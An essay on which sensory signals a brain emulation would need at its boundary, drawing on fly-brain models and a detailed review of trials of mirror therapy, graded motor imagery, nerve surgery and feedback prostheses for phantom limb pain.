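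Silence is abnormal for fibres that fire at rest, such as those in the vestibular nerves. When the head turns, firing rises on one side and falls on the other, and the brain interprets the difference as rotation. If an infection suddenly silences one nerve, the person feels violent spinning and nausea, often for days, even while lying still. People who lose both nerves are unsteady, and their vision jumps when they walk, but they don't usually feel constant spinning because the two sides still match.

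Losing the signals from both vestibular nerves equally would be much safer for an emulation than losing them from only one. When an infection damages one nerve, the imbalance causes a sensation of spinning. This fades even if the nerve never recovers, because the brain adjusts to the imbalance. An emulation with fixed connections might not be able to make that adjustment.

Kuffler, FitzHugh and Barlow found in 1957 that a cat's retinal ganglion cells keep firing in complete darkness. An emulation with a silent optic nerve would therefore be more like a person blinded by nerve damage than a person in a dark room, and it could have the visual hallucinations that some people have after losing their sight. Muscle sensors, blood pressure sensors and the skin's cold-sensing fibres also fire at rest.

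### Frozen values, noise, recordings and a closed loop

A developer could instead hold each fibre at its last known firing rate. This would keep average firing rates normal, but the rates might come from a bad moment. A scan of preserved tissue shows structure but not the impulses that were travelling through it, so the developer would need recordings made beforehand. If the donor was dying and short of breath, the software could keep the emulation in that state indefinitely. If the donor's head was turning, the emulation might feel endless rotation. A frozen signal also wouldn't weaken over time, as a real receptor's response to a constant stimulus does. Normal averages may not be enough to prevent hallucinations, since the simulated network of Reichert and colleagues eventually hallucinated when given a single unchanging image.

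Random noise at normal rates would also preserve the averages, but it would lose the relationships between fibres. Suppose 1,000 fibres from a leg each fire at random about ten times a second. A neuron that receives input from all of them gets 10,000 impulses a second, give or take about 100 (the square root of 10,000), so its input is almost constant. When a real leg moves, many fibres change together, and if they all rose to 15 impulses a second, the total would rise by half. Neurons that receive input from only a few fibres would instead get a signal that fluctuated constantly without carrying any information. Noise on the pain fibres would be dangerous, since even one impulse a second might hurt.

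Minnick and colleagues tested how background noise affected their fly network. Without noise, a group of neurons that detect approaching objects made an escape neuron fire about 45 times a second. When every neuron also received random input at 2 impulses a second, these neurons raised the escape neuron's rate by only 24.5 impulses a second, and with noise at 10 impulses a second, by only 5.2. The response to sugar became too weak to pass their test even at the lowest noise level.

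But noise also made some results more realistic. In the silent network, stimulating the steering neuron DNa02 increased leg activity on its own side. With background noise, it slightly reduced that activity, which is closer to what happens in a living fly. A silent network can't show inhibition because there is no activity to reduce. The team added noise to the whole network, not just its inputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about noise at a boundary.

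A recording from a resting person would preserve both the averages and the relationships between fibres. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest recording nerves and the spinal cord to check a simulated body against real signals, and point out that a recording allows identical tests of different versions of an emulation. At five bytes per impulse, a minute of the signals in the table would take about 10 gigabytes, so storage wouldn't be a problem. But the recording would be hard to make, because researchers can currently record from only a tiny fraction of a person's nerve fibres at once.

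A recording also can't respond to the emulation, so if the emulation tried to lift its arm, it would still receive signals from an arm lying on a bed. For a few hours this would probably be no worse than a nerve block, which rarely hurts. Recorded breathing could be tolerable too, since Banzett's paralysed volunteers tolerated a ventilator's fixed breaths while their carbon dioxide was low.

An emulation can act and correct errors only in a closed loop, where its commands move a simulated body and the body's state sets the next signals. Closing the loop can also introduce faults, even when a signal looks right in isolation. Muñoz Arias gave his simulated flies halteres, the small vibrating organs that flies use as gyroscopes. The steering signals correctly opposed a roll when he only measured them, but failed to correct disturbances when he let them control the flying body.

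A developer could combine these policies by keeping the pain fibres silent, sending steady matching signals along the two vestibular nerves, and connecting the lungs in a closed loop long before the legs worked.

### The fly's brain and its virtual body

The virtual fly from Eon Systems is an example of a brain model cut off from the nerve cord. The company connected a model of about 140,000 brain neurons to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Sugar on a virtual leg activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae. The software reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from the brain to the cord. One sets forward speed, two types control steering, and others start grooming. Separate controllers, some trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs.

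Eon compares these neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let you predict what the car will do without modelling the engine. The company acknowledges that the activity in the visual system is "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects behaviour, and that extending the model to the nerve cord would be useful.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* criticises Eon's public claim to have uploaded a fruit fly. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. The article argues that a short script could replace the brain model (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and Eon's video would look much the same. *The digital sphinx* makes a similar point by connecting a worm's nervous system to a fly's body, which also produced lifelike behaviour after training.

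This is a strong criticism of the video as evidence for the brain model. It also matters for welfare, because an emulation could be in distress while its avatar walks normally. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's claim by calling for agreed success criteria. These criteria should cover the signals at the boundary as well as the brain.

Part of Eon's problem was that the scan left out the body. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, told Mindplex (*So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*) that the team couldn't trace the motor neurons without a body scan, and that the company plans to scan both brain and body in future. A human scan that stopped at the neck would leave a similar gap, because developers would have the cut ends of the fibres but would have to work out which part of the body each one served.

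The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* describes a map of the fly's brain and nerve cord together, published in Nature in June 2026. Most neurons that control a body part receive their strongest input from sensory neurons in the same part, and the central brain only weakly influences these local loops. The team inferred this from the wiring and has not yet tested it in living flies, and people may depend more on the brain than flies do. But if most of a fly's actions come from local loops, Eon's cut between the brain and nerve cord removed many of the circuits that produce them.

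Minnick's and Muñoz Arias's models both include the cord. Muñoz Arias's networks have 16,000 to 18,000 sensory neurons and about 800 motor neurons, so the software has far more fibres to drive than to read. Several of his findings suggest how an interface can go wrong:

- The resistance of a leg to a push depended on how fast the leg's sensors could fire. He guessed a maximum of 200 impulses a second, and at 100 the reflex disappeared.
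- One of the two flies would turn with a rotating pattern only to the right. Researchers hadn't identified many of the neurons in its left visual system, so missing labels in the data looked like a neurological disorder.
- Sugar under the feet never made either fly extend its proboscis, although it does in living flies. The signal entered the network correctly but faded along the way.

He also replaced the muscles with motors and artificial muscles, in 20 versions for each fly. The leg reflex still worked in 39 of the 40 versions, but walking speed varied from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second. Walking used one of the controllers he had added, so its speed is weak evidence about the wiring. The reflex result suggests that some functions can work with a crude body as long as the sensory signals are about right.

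### Which signals to supply first

The order of priority for supplying signals to an emulated person should depend on how bad losing each signal would be, how good the evidence is, and how easily software could prevent the harm.

1. Carbon dioxide and lung signals come first. Air hunger was severe even in paralysed volunteers, and a few equations could probably prevent most of it.
2. The emulation needs hearing or sight, and at least one reliable way to answer, so that it can report distress as the man with locked-in Guillain-Barré syndrome could not.
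3. Pain fibres should stay silent. Silence is nearly normal for them, and nerve blocks relieved most of Vaso's amputees.
4. The two vestibular nerves should fire at matching rates. Sudden loss on one side causes spinning and nausea in people, and steady firing at equal rates is easy to simulate.
5. Blood pressure signals, body temperature and hormones such as leptin should have normal values. Constants would probably be enough to prevent problems such as the hunger of people without leptin.
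6. Sight and sound should become detailed and varied. Hebb's volunteers hallucinated when both were monotonous, though lying still for days may have contributed.
7. Joint position and touch can come later, preferably together with skin temperature. Ian Waterman's early distress eased as he regained control of his body by sight. The case for including temperature is weaker, since it depends mainly on Craig's hypothesis and one patient with a painful partial block.
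8. Signals from the heart, stomach and bladder can wait longest. Most people who lost them through transplants, ulcer surgery or spinal injury did not find their absence distressing in itself.

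## Mirror therapy, graded motor imagery and virtual reality

An emulation that could see its virtual body but not feel it would have to rely on sight to know where its limbs were. Therapists have tested something similar in amputees since the 1990s, when V. S. Ramachandran began using a mirror to show them a moving limb in place of the missing one.

### How the treatments work

In mirror therapy, the patient places an upright mirror between the intact limb and the stump, facing the intact limb. A mirror box is a small version for hands. From the right angle, the reflection of a right hand looks like a left hand. The patient slowly moves the intact limb, tries to make the phantom do the same, and sees what looks like both limbs moving. Chan, Witt and colleagues (2007), in *Mirror therapy for phantom limb pain*, asked leg amputees to do this for 15 minutes a day for four weeks.

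Some people can't start with a mirror because moving hurts too much. This is common in complex regional pain syndrome (CRPS), a severe, lasting pain in a limb that usually follows an injury. *Graded motor imagery is effective for long-standing complex regional pain syndrome* (2004) suggests that this is why mirror therapy fails in chronic CRPS. The pain researcher Lorimer Moseley therefore developed graded motor imagery, which builds up to the mirror in three stages:

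1. **Left-right judgement.** The patient looks at photographs of hands or feet and decides quickly whether each is a left or a right. People tend to do this by imagining their own limb in the same position, so the task uses brain areas that plan movement without requiring any movement.
2. **Imagined movement.** The patient imagines moving the affected limb into the position in each photograph.
3. **Mirror therapy.** The patient moves the intact limb in front of a mirror.

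In Moseley (2006), *Graded motor imagery for pathologic pain*, each stage lasted two weeks. Moseley (2009), in *Reflections, imagery, and illusions*, reports that CRPS patients practised for about ten minutes of every waking hour. Rierola‐Fochs, Terradas‐Monllor and colleagues (2025), in *Graded Motor Imagery (GRAMI Protocol) for Phantom Limb Pain*, used a gentler home schedule of three weeks per stage, with a phone app for the first two stages. The photographs progressed from limbs in neutral positions to limbs handling everyday objects.

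A screen or headset can replace the mirror. *A novel mixed reality system to manage phantom pain in-home* (Annapureddy, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that films the intact leg and displays a mirrored copy in place of the missing one while the patient plays games. In *Traditional and augmented reality mirror therapy* (Rothgangel, Braun and colleagues, 2018), some patients used an ordinary mirror for four weeks and then an augmented reality version remotely. When the display copies the intact limb, the two limbs can't do different things, which is also a drawback of a mirror.

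Phantom motor execution avoids this by using the stump. An above-elbow amputee who tries to open or close the missing hand tenses the remaining arm muscles in a different pattern for each movement. In Ortiz-Catalan, Guðmundsdóttir and colleagues (2016), *Phantom motor execution facilitated by machine learning and augmented reality*, electrodes on the stump picked up these patterns and software learned to recognise them. In two-hour sessions, patients watched live video of themselves with a virtual arm attached to the stump, and moved that arm by trying to move the phantom. They also used phantom movements to steer a racing car and to match the postures of an arm on the screen.

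*PhantomAR* uses a headset for a similar purpose and lets the wearer pick up virtual objects with an arm or a tentacle. Its trial with eight amputees assessed usability and whether the limb felt like their own.

Patients can exercise a phantom limb without equipment. In *Effects of phantom exercises on pain, mobility, and quality of life*, patients placed the intact leg where they felt the phantom leg, moved both legs in opposite directions, returned them to the starting position, and repeated this up to 15 times.

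Lendaro, Van der Sluis and colleagues (2024), in *Extended reality used in the treatment of phantom limb pain*, compared phantom motor execution with imagined movement. Patients in the imagery group watched a virtual limb move by itself and imagined making the same movements. They had to keep their muscles relaxed, and a warning appeared if electrodes detected tension.

### What the trials found

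| Trial | Patients | Treatment | Comparison | Change in pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 22 leg amputees | Mirror | Covered mirror, or imagery | Fell in 6 of 6 with the mirror, 1 of 6 with it covered and 2 of 6 with imagery |
| Moseley (2006) | 51 people with phantom limb pain or CRPS | Graded motor imagery | Physiotherapy and usual care | Fell by 23.4 points out of 100, against 10.5 |
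| Rothgangel and colleagues | 75 leg amputees | Mirror | Exercises without a mirror | Fell by 26.3%, against 6.9% (not significant) |
| Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues | 14 arm amputees | Phantom motor execution | None | Fell by 32% to 51%, depending on the measure |
| Lendaro and colleagues | 81 arm and leg amputees | Phantom motor execution | Imagery with a virtual limb | Fell by 64.5%, against 68.2% |
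| Rierola‐Fochs and colleagues | 36 arm and leg amputees | Graded motor imagery | Usual medication | Median fell from 5.25 to 3.25 out of 10, against no change from 5 |

Chan's trial had a good comparison group, which, as Scientific American explains, made the same movements as the mirror group but with the mirror covered, so any difference between the groups should come from seeing the reflection. *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Mirror Therapy* (Finn, Perry and colleagues, 2017) found a similar result in 15 men who had lost an arm. Pain fell from 44.1 to 27.5 out of 100 with the mirror and did not improve significantly in the comparison group. But both trials were tiny, and the patients knew whether they could see a reflection.

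Rothgangel's trial was larger and better designed. PEDro, a database of physiotherapy trials, gives it 8 out of 10 for quality, compared with 3 for Chan's and 5 for Moseley's. The percentages in the table come from *COVID‐19*, a review of remote care for people with limb loss. They favour mirror therapy, but the difference at four weeks could easily be chance. At six months, people in the traditional mirror group had shorter spells of pain than the others. The augmented reality version added no benefit, which Rothgangel's team thought was because patients didn't feel that the virtual leg was theirs.

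Moseley's 13-point advantage is more encouraging and was still present six months later. *Graded motor imagery for chronic pain* reports that the benefit did not differ significantly between people with phantom limb pain and people with CRPS, but most of the patients had CRPS, so the trial is weak evidence about amputees. The trial by Rierola-Fochs and colleagues included only amputees. Its published odds imply that about 11 of 18 treated patients had a worthwhile reduction in pain, compared with 3 of 18 in the other group. But the treated patients also received more attention, including home visits before each stage, and their quality of life, mobility and depression did not improve significantly.

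Lendaro's trial, the largest of phantom motor execution, tested the hypothesis that execution works better than imagery. Ortiz-Catalan, who designed the treatment and owns shares in a company connected with it, had expected that result, but the difference between the groups was close to zero (an effect size of 0.07, where 0.2 counts as small).

It is harder to say how much either treatment helped, because there was no untreated group. Patients spent about 30 hours with their therapists, who had told them that the treatment was proven. The main measure added up ratings for 15 descriptions of pain, such as "stabbing" and "fearful". Six months after treatment, this total was still more than 40% below its starting level in both groups. On a 0-to-10 scale of pain intensity, though, the improvement had almost disappeared, with the execution group 0.4 points better than before treatment and the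 imagery group slightly worse.

The treatments may have made the pain less distressing for longer than they made it less intense. The share of patients who called their pain "punishing" or "cruel" fell from 34% before treatment to 6% at the end, and was 12.5% at six months. The share who called it "aching" fell from 70% to 35%, then rose to 55%. Some patients had dropped out by six months, so these figures are only suggestive.

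### What the reviews conclude

Systematic reviews disagree about mirror therapy. *Effects of mirror therapy on phantom limb sensation and phantom limb pain* (2021) found "fair-quality" evidence that it helps. *Effect of mirror therapy in the treatment of phantom limb pain* (2022) included only the most rigorous trials and found no evidence that it does.

A later meta-analysis of eleven studies helps explain the disagreement. On a 100-point scale, mirror therapy reduced pain by about 9 points more than the comparison treatments, but by only 4 points more than a sham, such as a covered mirror. The true difference from a sham could plausibly range from a 16-point benefit to a 7-point harm. Graded motor imagery had a 21-point advantage, while imagined movement alone had no effect. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as very low, the lowest grade on the standard scale.

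More recent reviews don't change these conclusions much. The O&P EDGE's *Graded motor imagery may reduce phantom limb pain* describes a review that found benefits from all three stages and the largest benefit from the full sequence. *Pharmacological Therapies for Pain Management in Patients With Amputation*, from June 2026, cites an analysis of ten mirror trials with 450 patients, which found a short-term benefit but no evidence for long-term use. For virtual reality, *Use of virtual reality for the management of phantom limb pain* (2023) accepted studies that measured pain before and after as little as one session, so it provides little evidence about whether relief lasts.

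Graded motor imagery has the best results, but they come from few patients. Mirror therapy alone probably helps some people for a while, though much of that benefit may not come from the reflection.

### Why they might work

If phantom limb pain comes from a mismatch between motor commands and missing feedback, seeing the limb move as commanded should relieve it. Chan's results fit this idea, but Ortiz-Catalan's fit it less well, because patients spent only about a third of the treatment watching a realistic arm on their own body. When they steered the racing car, they saw their commands take effect, but not as the movement of a hand. Ortiz-Catalan and his colleagues also cite a trial in which patients got relief without seeing a limb.

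**Restoring the body map.** Many therapists have assumed that the missing hand's area in the cortex shrinks and that exercise restores it. *The Efficacy of Therapies for Phantom Limb Pain in Amputees* describes a 2020 study by Thøgersen and colleagues that seems to support this. After two weeks of practice with a virtual hand, pain fell by 32%, and the lip area moved about 4.6 millimetres towards its normal position. People whose lip area moved further tended to have less pain. But the researchers could measure this shift in only five people.

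Scans before and after amputation show that the brain's map of the hand barely changes, so there may be nothing to restore. Hunter Schone, one of the researchers behind those scans, told Askham that trying to undo remapping is futile and that treating the remaining nerves may be more successful. He is probably right about remapping. But while stable maps are a reason to doubt the theory behind mirror therapy, they are not a reason to doubt the pain scores of people who have tried it, and the treatments could still work for another reason.

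Attention may explain why these treatments help, because patients have to concentrate on a limb they may have been avoiding. Moseley (2005), in *Is successful rehabilitation of complex regional pain syndrome due to sustained attention*, tested this in people with CRPS after a broken wrist. Rierola-Fochs and colleagues report that the usual order of stages worked better than a different order. All the patients had to attend to the limb, so attention can't be the whole explanation, at least in CRPS.

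**Exercising the phantom.** In Ortiz-Catalan's stochastic entanglement theory, using the limb's old circuits separates them from the pain circuits. Attempting to move the phantom should do this better than imagining the movement, but Lendaro's trial found no difference. The theory could still be right if imagery uses enough of the same circuits. An earlier trial described in *Recent advances in understanding and managing phantom limb pain* doesn't settle the question, because it combined phantom exercises with imagery and muscle relaxation.

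Patients know whether they are looking at a reflection, and the small advantage over sham treatments suggests that their expectations affect the results. Lendaro and colleagues argue that a placebo typically reduces phantom limb pain by about 20%, much less than the reduction in their trial. But that figure comes from drug trials, and 30 hours of games with a friendly therapist may have a stronger placebo effect than a pill.

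None of these explanations requires the pain to start in the brain. Fibres from the brainstem can suppress pain signals in the dorsal horn, so a mental exercise could reduce pain that starts in a damaged nerve. A brain-only emulation would have no dorsal horn for those fibres to act on.

### When treatment makes pain worse

In Chan's trial, pain worsened in three people who used a covered mirror and four who used imagery, according to Miranda Hitti of CBS News. It worsened for nobody in the mirror group, but two people in that group briefly grieved when they saw the reflected leg. Trying to move a limb without seeing it respond may therefore harm some people, though with six people per group, the difference could be due to chance.

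Other patients find the mirror itself unpleasant. In 2009, Roberto Casale and colleagues reported that 29 of 33 leg amputees had a bad reaction to it, most often dizziness and confusion.

Lendaro and colleagues state that nobody reported an adverse effect, but some patients finished with more pain than they started with. The largest increase was 16.6 points on a 45-point scale. That figure must be at least partly an estimate for missing data, because the scale uses whole numbers, but other patients had increases of 7 to 9 points. Their pain might have worsened without the treatment. The trial also excluded anyone whose pain rose above 4 out of 10 when they moved or imagined moving the phantom, so it can't show whether the treatment is safe for those people.

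### A virtual limb for an emulation

An emulation's software could show it two complete arms at any time without a mirror, and could move them by reading the brain's motor commands directly instead of inferring them from a stump. It is unclear whether seeing the arms would be enough if they sent no touch or position signals.

Mirror therapy doesn't settle this, because it relies on more than sight. Patients feel the intact hand move while watching its reflection. In phantom motor execution, they also receive signals from the tensed muscles of the stump. The closest test is Lendaro's imagery group, who kept their muscles relaxed while they watched a limb move by itself. They improved as much as the motor execution group, which gives some reason to think that sight and imagination can help without matching sensations from the limb. But they still had normal feeling in the rest of their bodies,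 and the trial had no untreated group, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from what they saw.

Evidence from nerve blocks is less encouraging. For some people with particularly complete blocks, looking at the numb arm didn't move the phantom into it. Sight may have less influence on the felt body when no other signals support it, and an emulation with a visible but numb body would lack those signals.

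An emulation could see its limbs all day, while amputees in these trials practised for minutes or hours. This constant view might prevent the relapse that follows treatment. But about seven in ten of Lendaro's patients had a prosthesis, and those who used one wore it for about ten hours a day. They were still in pain. Seeing a limb is evidently not enough for everyone, though the trial doesn't show that prostheses are useless, because it recruited only people with pain.

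The limb's appearance and position may affect how well the treatment works. In *Mirror therapy versus augmented/virtual reality applications*, Rothgangel and Bekrater-Bodmann suggest that the benefit could depend on how realistic the movements are and how the patient perceives the phantom. The evidence on telescoped phantoms conflicts. Jens Foell and colleagues found in 2014 that people with telescoping got less relief from mirror therapy, but Rothgangel's trial suggested that they were among those who benefited. Thøgersen's team displayed the virtual hand where each patient felt the phantom. A developer could do the same for an emulation that felt its arms hovering, then gradually move the virtual arms to a normal position.

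If the treatments work through learning, they would do little for an emulation with fixed connections. If they work by resolving a mismatch, they should help such an emulation immediately, but only while it is watching. The length of treatment would also depend on the emulation's speed. A four-week course would take less than seven hours of real time at 100 times normal speed, but more than nine years at the 1/120th speed of the Fudan simulation.

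The methods don't suit everyone, and an emulation could have some of the same limitations:

- **No vision.** A mirror or virtual limb is no use to someone who can't see it, and Rierola-Fochs and colleagues excluded people with visual impairments. An emulation without working visual input would be in the same position.
- **No motor output.** Phantom motor execution needs working muscles in the stump. *EEG-based brain–computer interface with immersive virtual reality for phantom limb pain* describes a system that reads imagined movement from the brain instead, which could help people with torn nerve roots or paralysis. Developers could do something similar if they couldn't interpret an emulation's motor commands.
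- **Loss of both sides.** A mirror needs an intact limb to reflect. Ortiz-Catalan's method doesn't, and two of his 14 patients had lost both arms, although he treated only the more painful side. An emulation with no feeling in either arm could use a virtual limb in the same way.

Giving an emulation of someone with healthy limbs a visible body from the start might prevent the pain that these treatments are meant to relieve, but nobody has tested the treatments as prevention in comparable people. A visible, responsive body is still worth providing because it would let the emulation learn to control its movements by sight, as Ian Waterman did. But it would be a poor substitute for signals from inside the body. Watching a virtual chest rise might prevent the panic of seeing it motionless, but it wouldn't replace the lung signals that relieve air hunger.

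## Nerve surgery and prostheses that restore sensation

Mirror therapy changes what amputees see, while two other treatments act on their cut nerves. Surgeons can give the nerves a new muscle to grow into, and engineers can build prostheses that stimulate the nerves whenever the prosthetic foot touches the ground. Both treatments may relieve phantom limb pain, though probably for different reasons. Only the prosthesis has an obvious equivalent in an emulation of a healthy person.

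### Giving a cut nerve a new muscle

In targeted muscle reinnervation, the surgeon tries to prevent a neuroma by connecting the cut nerve to a muscle that the patient can spare:

1. The surgeon frees the end of the cut nerve.
2. An electrical stimulator helps to find a small motor nerve that enters a nearby muscle.
3. The surgeon cuts that motor nerve and sews the end of the larger nerve to the part still attached to the muscle.
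4. Over the following months, fibres from the larger nerve grow into the muscle.

Surgeons in Chicago first performed the operation in 2002 to improve the control of artificial arms. When a patient tries to close the missing hand, the new muscle tenses and electrodes detect the contraction. The surgeons discovered by chance that the operation also relieved pain (Ramsey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of TMR Utilization*).

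A regenerative peripheral nerve interface is a simpler alternative. The surgeon places the end of the nerve in a small piece of muscle taken from elsewhere in the limb, and blood vessels and nerve fibres then grow into the muscle. This works with almost any nerve, because it doesn't require a spare motor nerve.

### What the surgical trials found

Dumanian and colleagues (2019) ran the first randomised trial of targeted reinnervation for pain after amputation. They compared it with the standard operation, in which the surgeon removes the neuroma and buries the nerve in muscle. According to NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, the team planned to recruit 200 people but stopped at 28. Only two of seven hospitals were ready in time, and some patients refused randomisation after learning more about the standard operation.

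After a year, the worst phantom pain in the past day had fallen on average from 5.8 to 2.6 out of 10 with reinnervation, while it had barely changed with the standard operation, from 3.9 to 4.1. This result is promising but uncertain. The changes differed by 3.4 points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 6.9. The reinnervation group also started with worse pain, so it had more room to improve.

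In a British series, 36 people had the operation an average of 11 years after amputation. Among ten arm patients, phantom pain rose from 6.4 to 7.3 in the first three months, then fell to 3.5 at six months and 2.0 at a year. This delay fits the months nerve fibres need to grow into a muscle better than it fits a placebo effect, which would probably have appeared sooner. But the series had no comparison group, and 70% of the operations had complications, including 12 cases in which a previously unnoticed neuroma began to hurt.

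The evidence for regenerative interfaces comes mainly from people who received them at the time of amputation. Gabriyanchik, Pirogov and colleagues (2026), in *Prophylactic Regenerative Peripheral Nerve Interfaces for Prevention of Postamputation Pain*, pooled three studies. None of the 97 people with the interfaces developed a painful neuroma, compared with 20 of the 99 who had ordinary nerve surgery. Phantom pain affected 32% of those with the interfaces and 67% of those without. None of the studies was randomised, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low.

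These figures also suggest that neuromas are not the main cause of phantom pain. About a third of the people with interfaces had phantom pain without a painful neuroma, and in the comparison group phantom pain was more than three times as common as painful neuromas. Activity in the dorsal root ganglia, spinal cord or brain could account for the rest.

It is unclear which operation is better. del Moral Preciado, Gurpegui and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Muscle Reinnervation (TMR) or Regenerative Peripheral Nerve Interface (RPNI)*, note that researchers have seldom compared them directly. Pettersen, Sassu and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical treatments for postamputation pain*, describe a double-blind trial that should help answer the question. It will randomly assign 110 amputees to targeted reinnervation, a regenerative interface or the standard operation, and follow them for four years.

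### At amputation or years later

Most comparisons between nerve surgery at the time of amputation and later surgery are unfair, so the large apparent advantage of operating early may be exaggerated. In an Australian study of 32 people, median phantom pain a year after surgery was 0 in those who had targeted reinnervation during the same hospital stay as the amputation, and 3.5 in those who had it later. But surgeons offered the later operation only to people who already had chronic pain, which many in the early group might never have developed even without the operation.

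One American hospital compared its first 100 below-knee amputees to have early reinnervation with the previous 100, who had ordinary amputations. Phantom pain affected 19% of the reinnervation group and 47% of the earlier group. Other changes in the hospital's care could explain some of the difference, and the hospital followed the earlier patients for about twice as long.

In *Targeted Muscle Reinnervation for Trauma-Related Amputees*, Fulton, Boothby and Phillips (2022) found no difference between early and late surgery for amputations caused by injury. Early surgery may also make further operations more likely. In Ramsey's series, 26.6% of people who had reinnervation during the amputation needed another operation on the limb, compared with 16.1% of those who had it later. Much of this difference came from wound problems, which a fresh amputation can cause even without reinnervation.

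NICE's *Targeted muscle reinnervation for managing limb amputation pain* (June 2025) allowed the operation for established pain, with extra monitoring, but restricted its preventive use to research. A Dutch trial, described in *Prevention of postamputation pain with targeted muscle reinnervation (PreventPAP trial)* (Tendijck, van Schaik and colleagues, 2025), should provide better evidence on prevention. The researchers plan to randomise 203 people who are losing a leg to vascular disease. For amputations above or through the knee, reinnervation needs an extra cut at the back of the thigh, so surgeons will make the same cut in the comparison group to keep patients from guessing their treatment.

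### Feeling through a prosthesis

A sensory-feedback prosthesis has sensors that control electrical stimulation of the user's nerves. In *Sensory feedback restoration in leg amputees improves walking speed, metabolic cost*, Petrini, Bumbasirevic and colleagues (2019) tested such a prosthesis with two people, aged 35 and 49, who had each lost a leg above the knee. Surgeons placed four electrodes in what remained of the tibial nerve, which used to serve the sole of the foot. Pressure sensors under the prosthetic foot and a sensor in the knee controlled the stimulation, so the users felt the ground under the missing foot and the bending of the missing knee.

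Both patients walked faster and with less effort when the feedback was on, and both had less phantom pain. This was a proof of concept, and two patients are too few to show how often the treatment works. The Hospitalist reports that three members of the team held shares in a company developing such devices.

Evidence for arms is similar. Page and colleagues (2018) implanted electrodes in the nerves and muscles of one person who had lost a hand many years earlier. The person's phantom pain eased after sessions of controlling a prosthetic hand and feeling touches through it. Control may have mattered as much as touch, since *Sensorimotor training and cortical reorganization* (2009) reports that phantom pain also fell in people who used muscle-controlled prostheses, which usually provide no artificial sense of touch.

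Several other methods have had encouraging results in very small groups. *Somatosensory restoration and neural control strategies in lower-limb prostheses* (Mariscal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes three leg amputees whose phantom pain fell by a worthwhile amount when a prosthesis stimulated the spinal cord instead of a nerve. It also describes an operation that joins two opposing muscles in the stump, so that tensing one stretches the other, much as in an intact leg. The few people who had this operation at the time of amputation have not developed phantom pain, but there was no comparison group, so some might have avoided it anyway.

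### Training amputees to tell touches apart

Patients can also receive meaningful signals through the skin of the stump. Flor, Denke and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of sensory discrimination training on cortical reorganisation and phantom limb pain*, trained people whose phantom pain had resisted other treatment. According to *Tactile acuity training for patients with chronic low back pain*, five patients received electrical pulses at eight neighbouring places on the stump. They had to identify the place and frequency of each pulse, and a therapist told them whether they were right. They trained for 90 minutes a day for two weeks.

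The trained patients' phantom pain fell more than that of patients who received only medical treatment. Those who got better at telling the pulses apart tended to have larger reductions in pain and larger changes in the cortex. Flor's team saw this as evidence that training reverses harmful reorganisation. But a correlation in five patients is very weak evidence of a cause, and later scans have shown that amputation barely changes the map of the hand. The trained patients also received far more attention than the others.

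### Quieter nerves or meaningful signals?

Nerve surgery might work by reducing ectopic firing. In *Targeted muscle reinnervation attenuates neuropathic pain and neuroma development*, the operation reduced neuromas and signs of pain in rats with a cut leg nerve. In people, it seems to help neuroma pain more reliably than phantom pain. *Upper limb prostheses* cites a review of 366 patients in which neuroma pain improved in 75% to 100% of cases and phantom pain in 45% to 80%. One would expect this difference if the operation reduces firing at the end of the nerve but some phantom pain starts elsewhere.

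Results from people who had reinnervation twice are consistent with this. *Revision targeted muscle reinnervation for management of neuropathic pain* (2026) compares patients whose pain had become "centralized", meaning that the spinal cord or brain was helping to sustain it, with the other patients. At the end of follow-up, average pain was 5.4 out of 10 in the centralized group and 3.3 in the others. The study was small, and centralized pain may be harder to treat by any method.

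But surgery may also supply new signals. Sensory fibres can grow into the new muscle or the skin over it, and touching that skin may then feel like touching the missing hand. So when surgery relieves pain, reduced nerve activity may not be the only reason.

Feedback could relieve phantom limb pain by giving the brain the signals it expects when the prosthesis moves. It could also relieve pain because activity in touch fibres suppresses pain signals in the dorsal horn, which is probably why rubbing a bumped elbow helps. If feedback works this second way, the pulses wouldn't need to match what the prosthesis is doing.

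The best test would use the same electrodes in the same people. In one session, the prosthesis would stimulate the nerve in step with walking, and in another it would replay the same pulses out of step. If both sessions relieved pain equally, the match between movement and sensation wouldn't matter. No published trial seems to have made this comparison, but some studies have tested stimulation unrelated to movement.

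According to *The Stochastic Entanglement and Phantom Motor Execution Hypotheses*, nobody had run a randomised trial of direct nerve stimulation for phantom pain as of 2018. Gilmore and colleagues published one in 2019. They placed thin wires near the leg nerves of 28 amputees with phantom or stump pain and adjusted the current until a comfortable tingling covered the painful area. The comparison group had wires but no current. Over the first four weeks, pain fell by at least half in 7 of 12 treated patients and 2 of 14 in the comparison group. The comparison group then switched to real stimulation. Some patients may have guessed their group from whether they felt tingling.

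Moseley, Zalucki and Wiech (2008) tested touch on the painful limb in 13 people with complex regional pain syndrome. About two weeks of touch alone did not change their pain, but it fell by 27 points out of 100 when they had to identify where each touch was and which of two probes had made it.

| Study | Stimulation | Did it match movement? | Did patients have to identify it? | Effect on pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
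| Petrini and colleagues | Leg nerve | Yes | No | Fell in both patients |
| Gilmore and colleagues | Leg nerves | No | No | Halved or better in 7 of 12, against 2 of 14 |
| Flor and colleagues | Skin of the stump | No | Yes | Fell more than with medical treatment |
| Moseley and colleagues | Skin of the painful limb | No | No | No change |
| Moseley and colleagues | Skin of the painful limb | No | Yes | Fell by 27 points out of 100 |

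Stimulation evidently doesn't have to match movement to relieve pain, but simple touches had no effect in Moseley's patients. Electrical pulses may work because they activate many touch fibres at once for hours a day, while discrimination training may work because people attend to the limb. A trial comparing matched and unmatched feedback is still needed to find out whether matching increases the relief.

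### Equivalents in an emulation

Connecting an emulation's boundary fibres to a simulated limb would be much like fitting a feedback prosthesis. When a virtual foot touched the floor, the software would activate the fibres that used to carry signals from the sole. It could do this far more precisely than an implant because it could control each fibre separately, whereas an electrode activates many at once.

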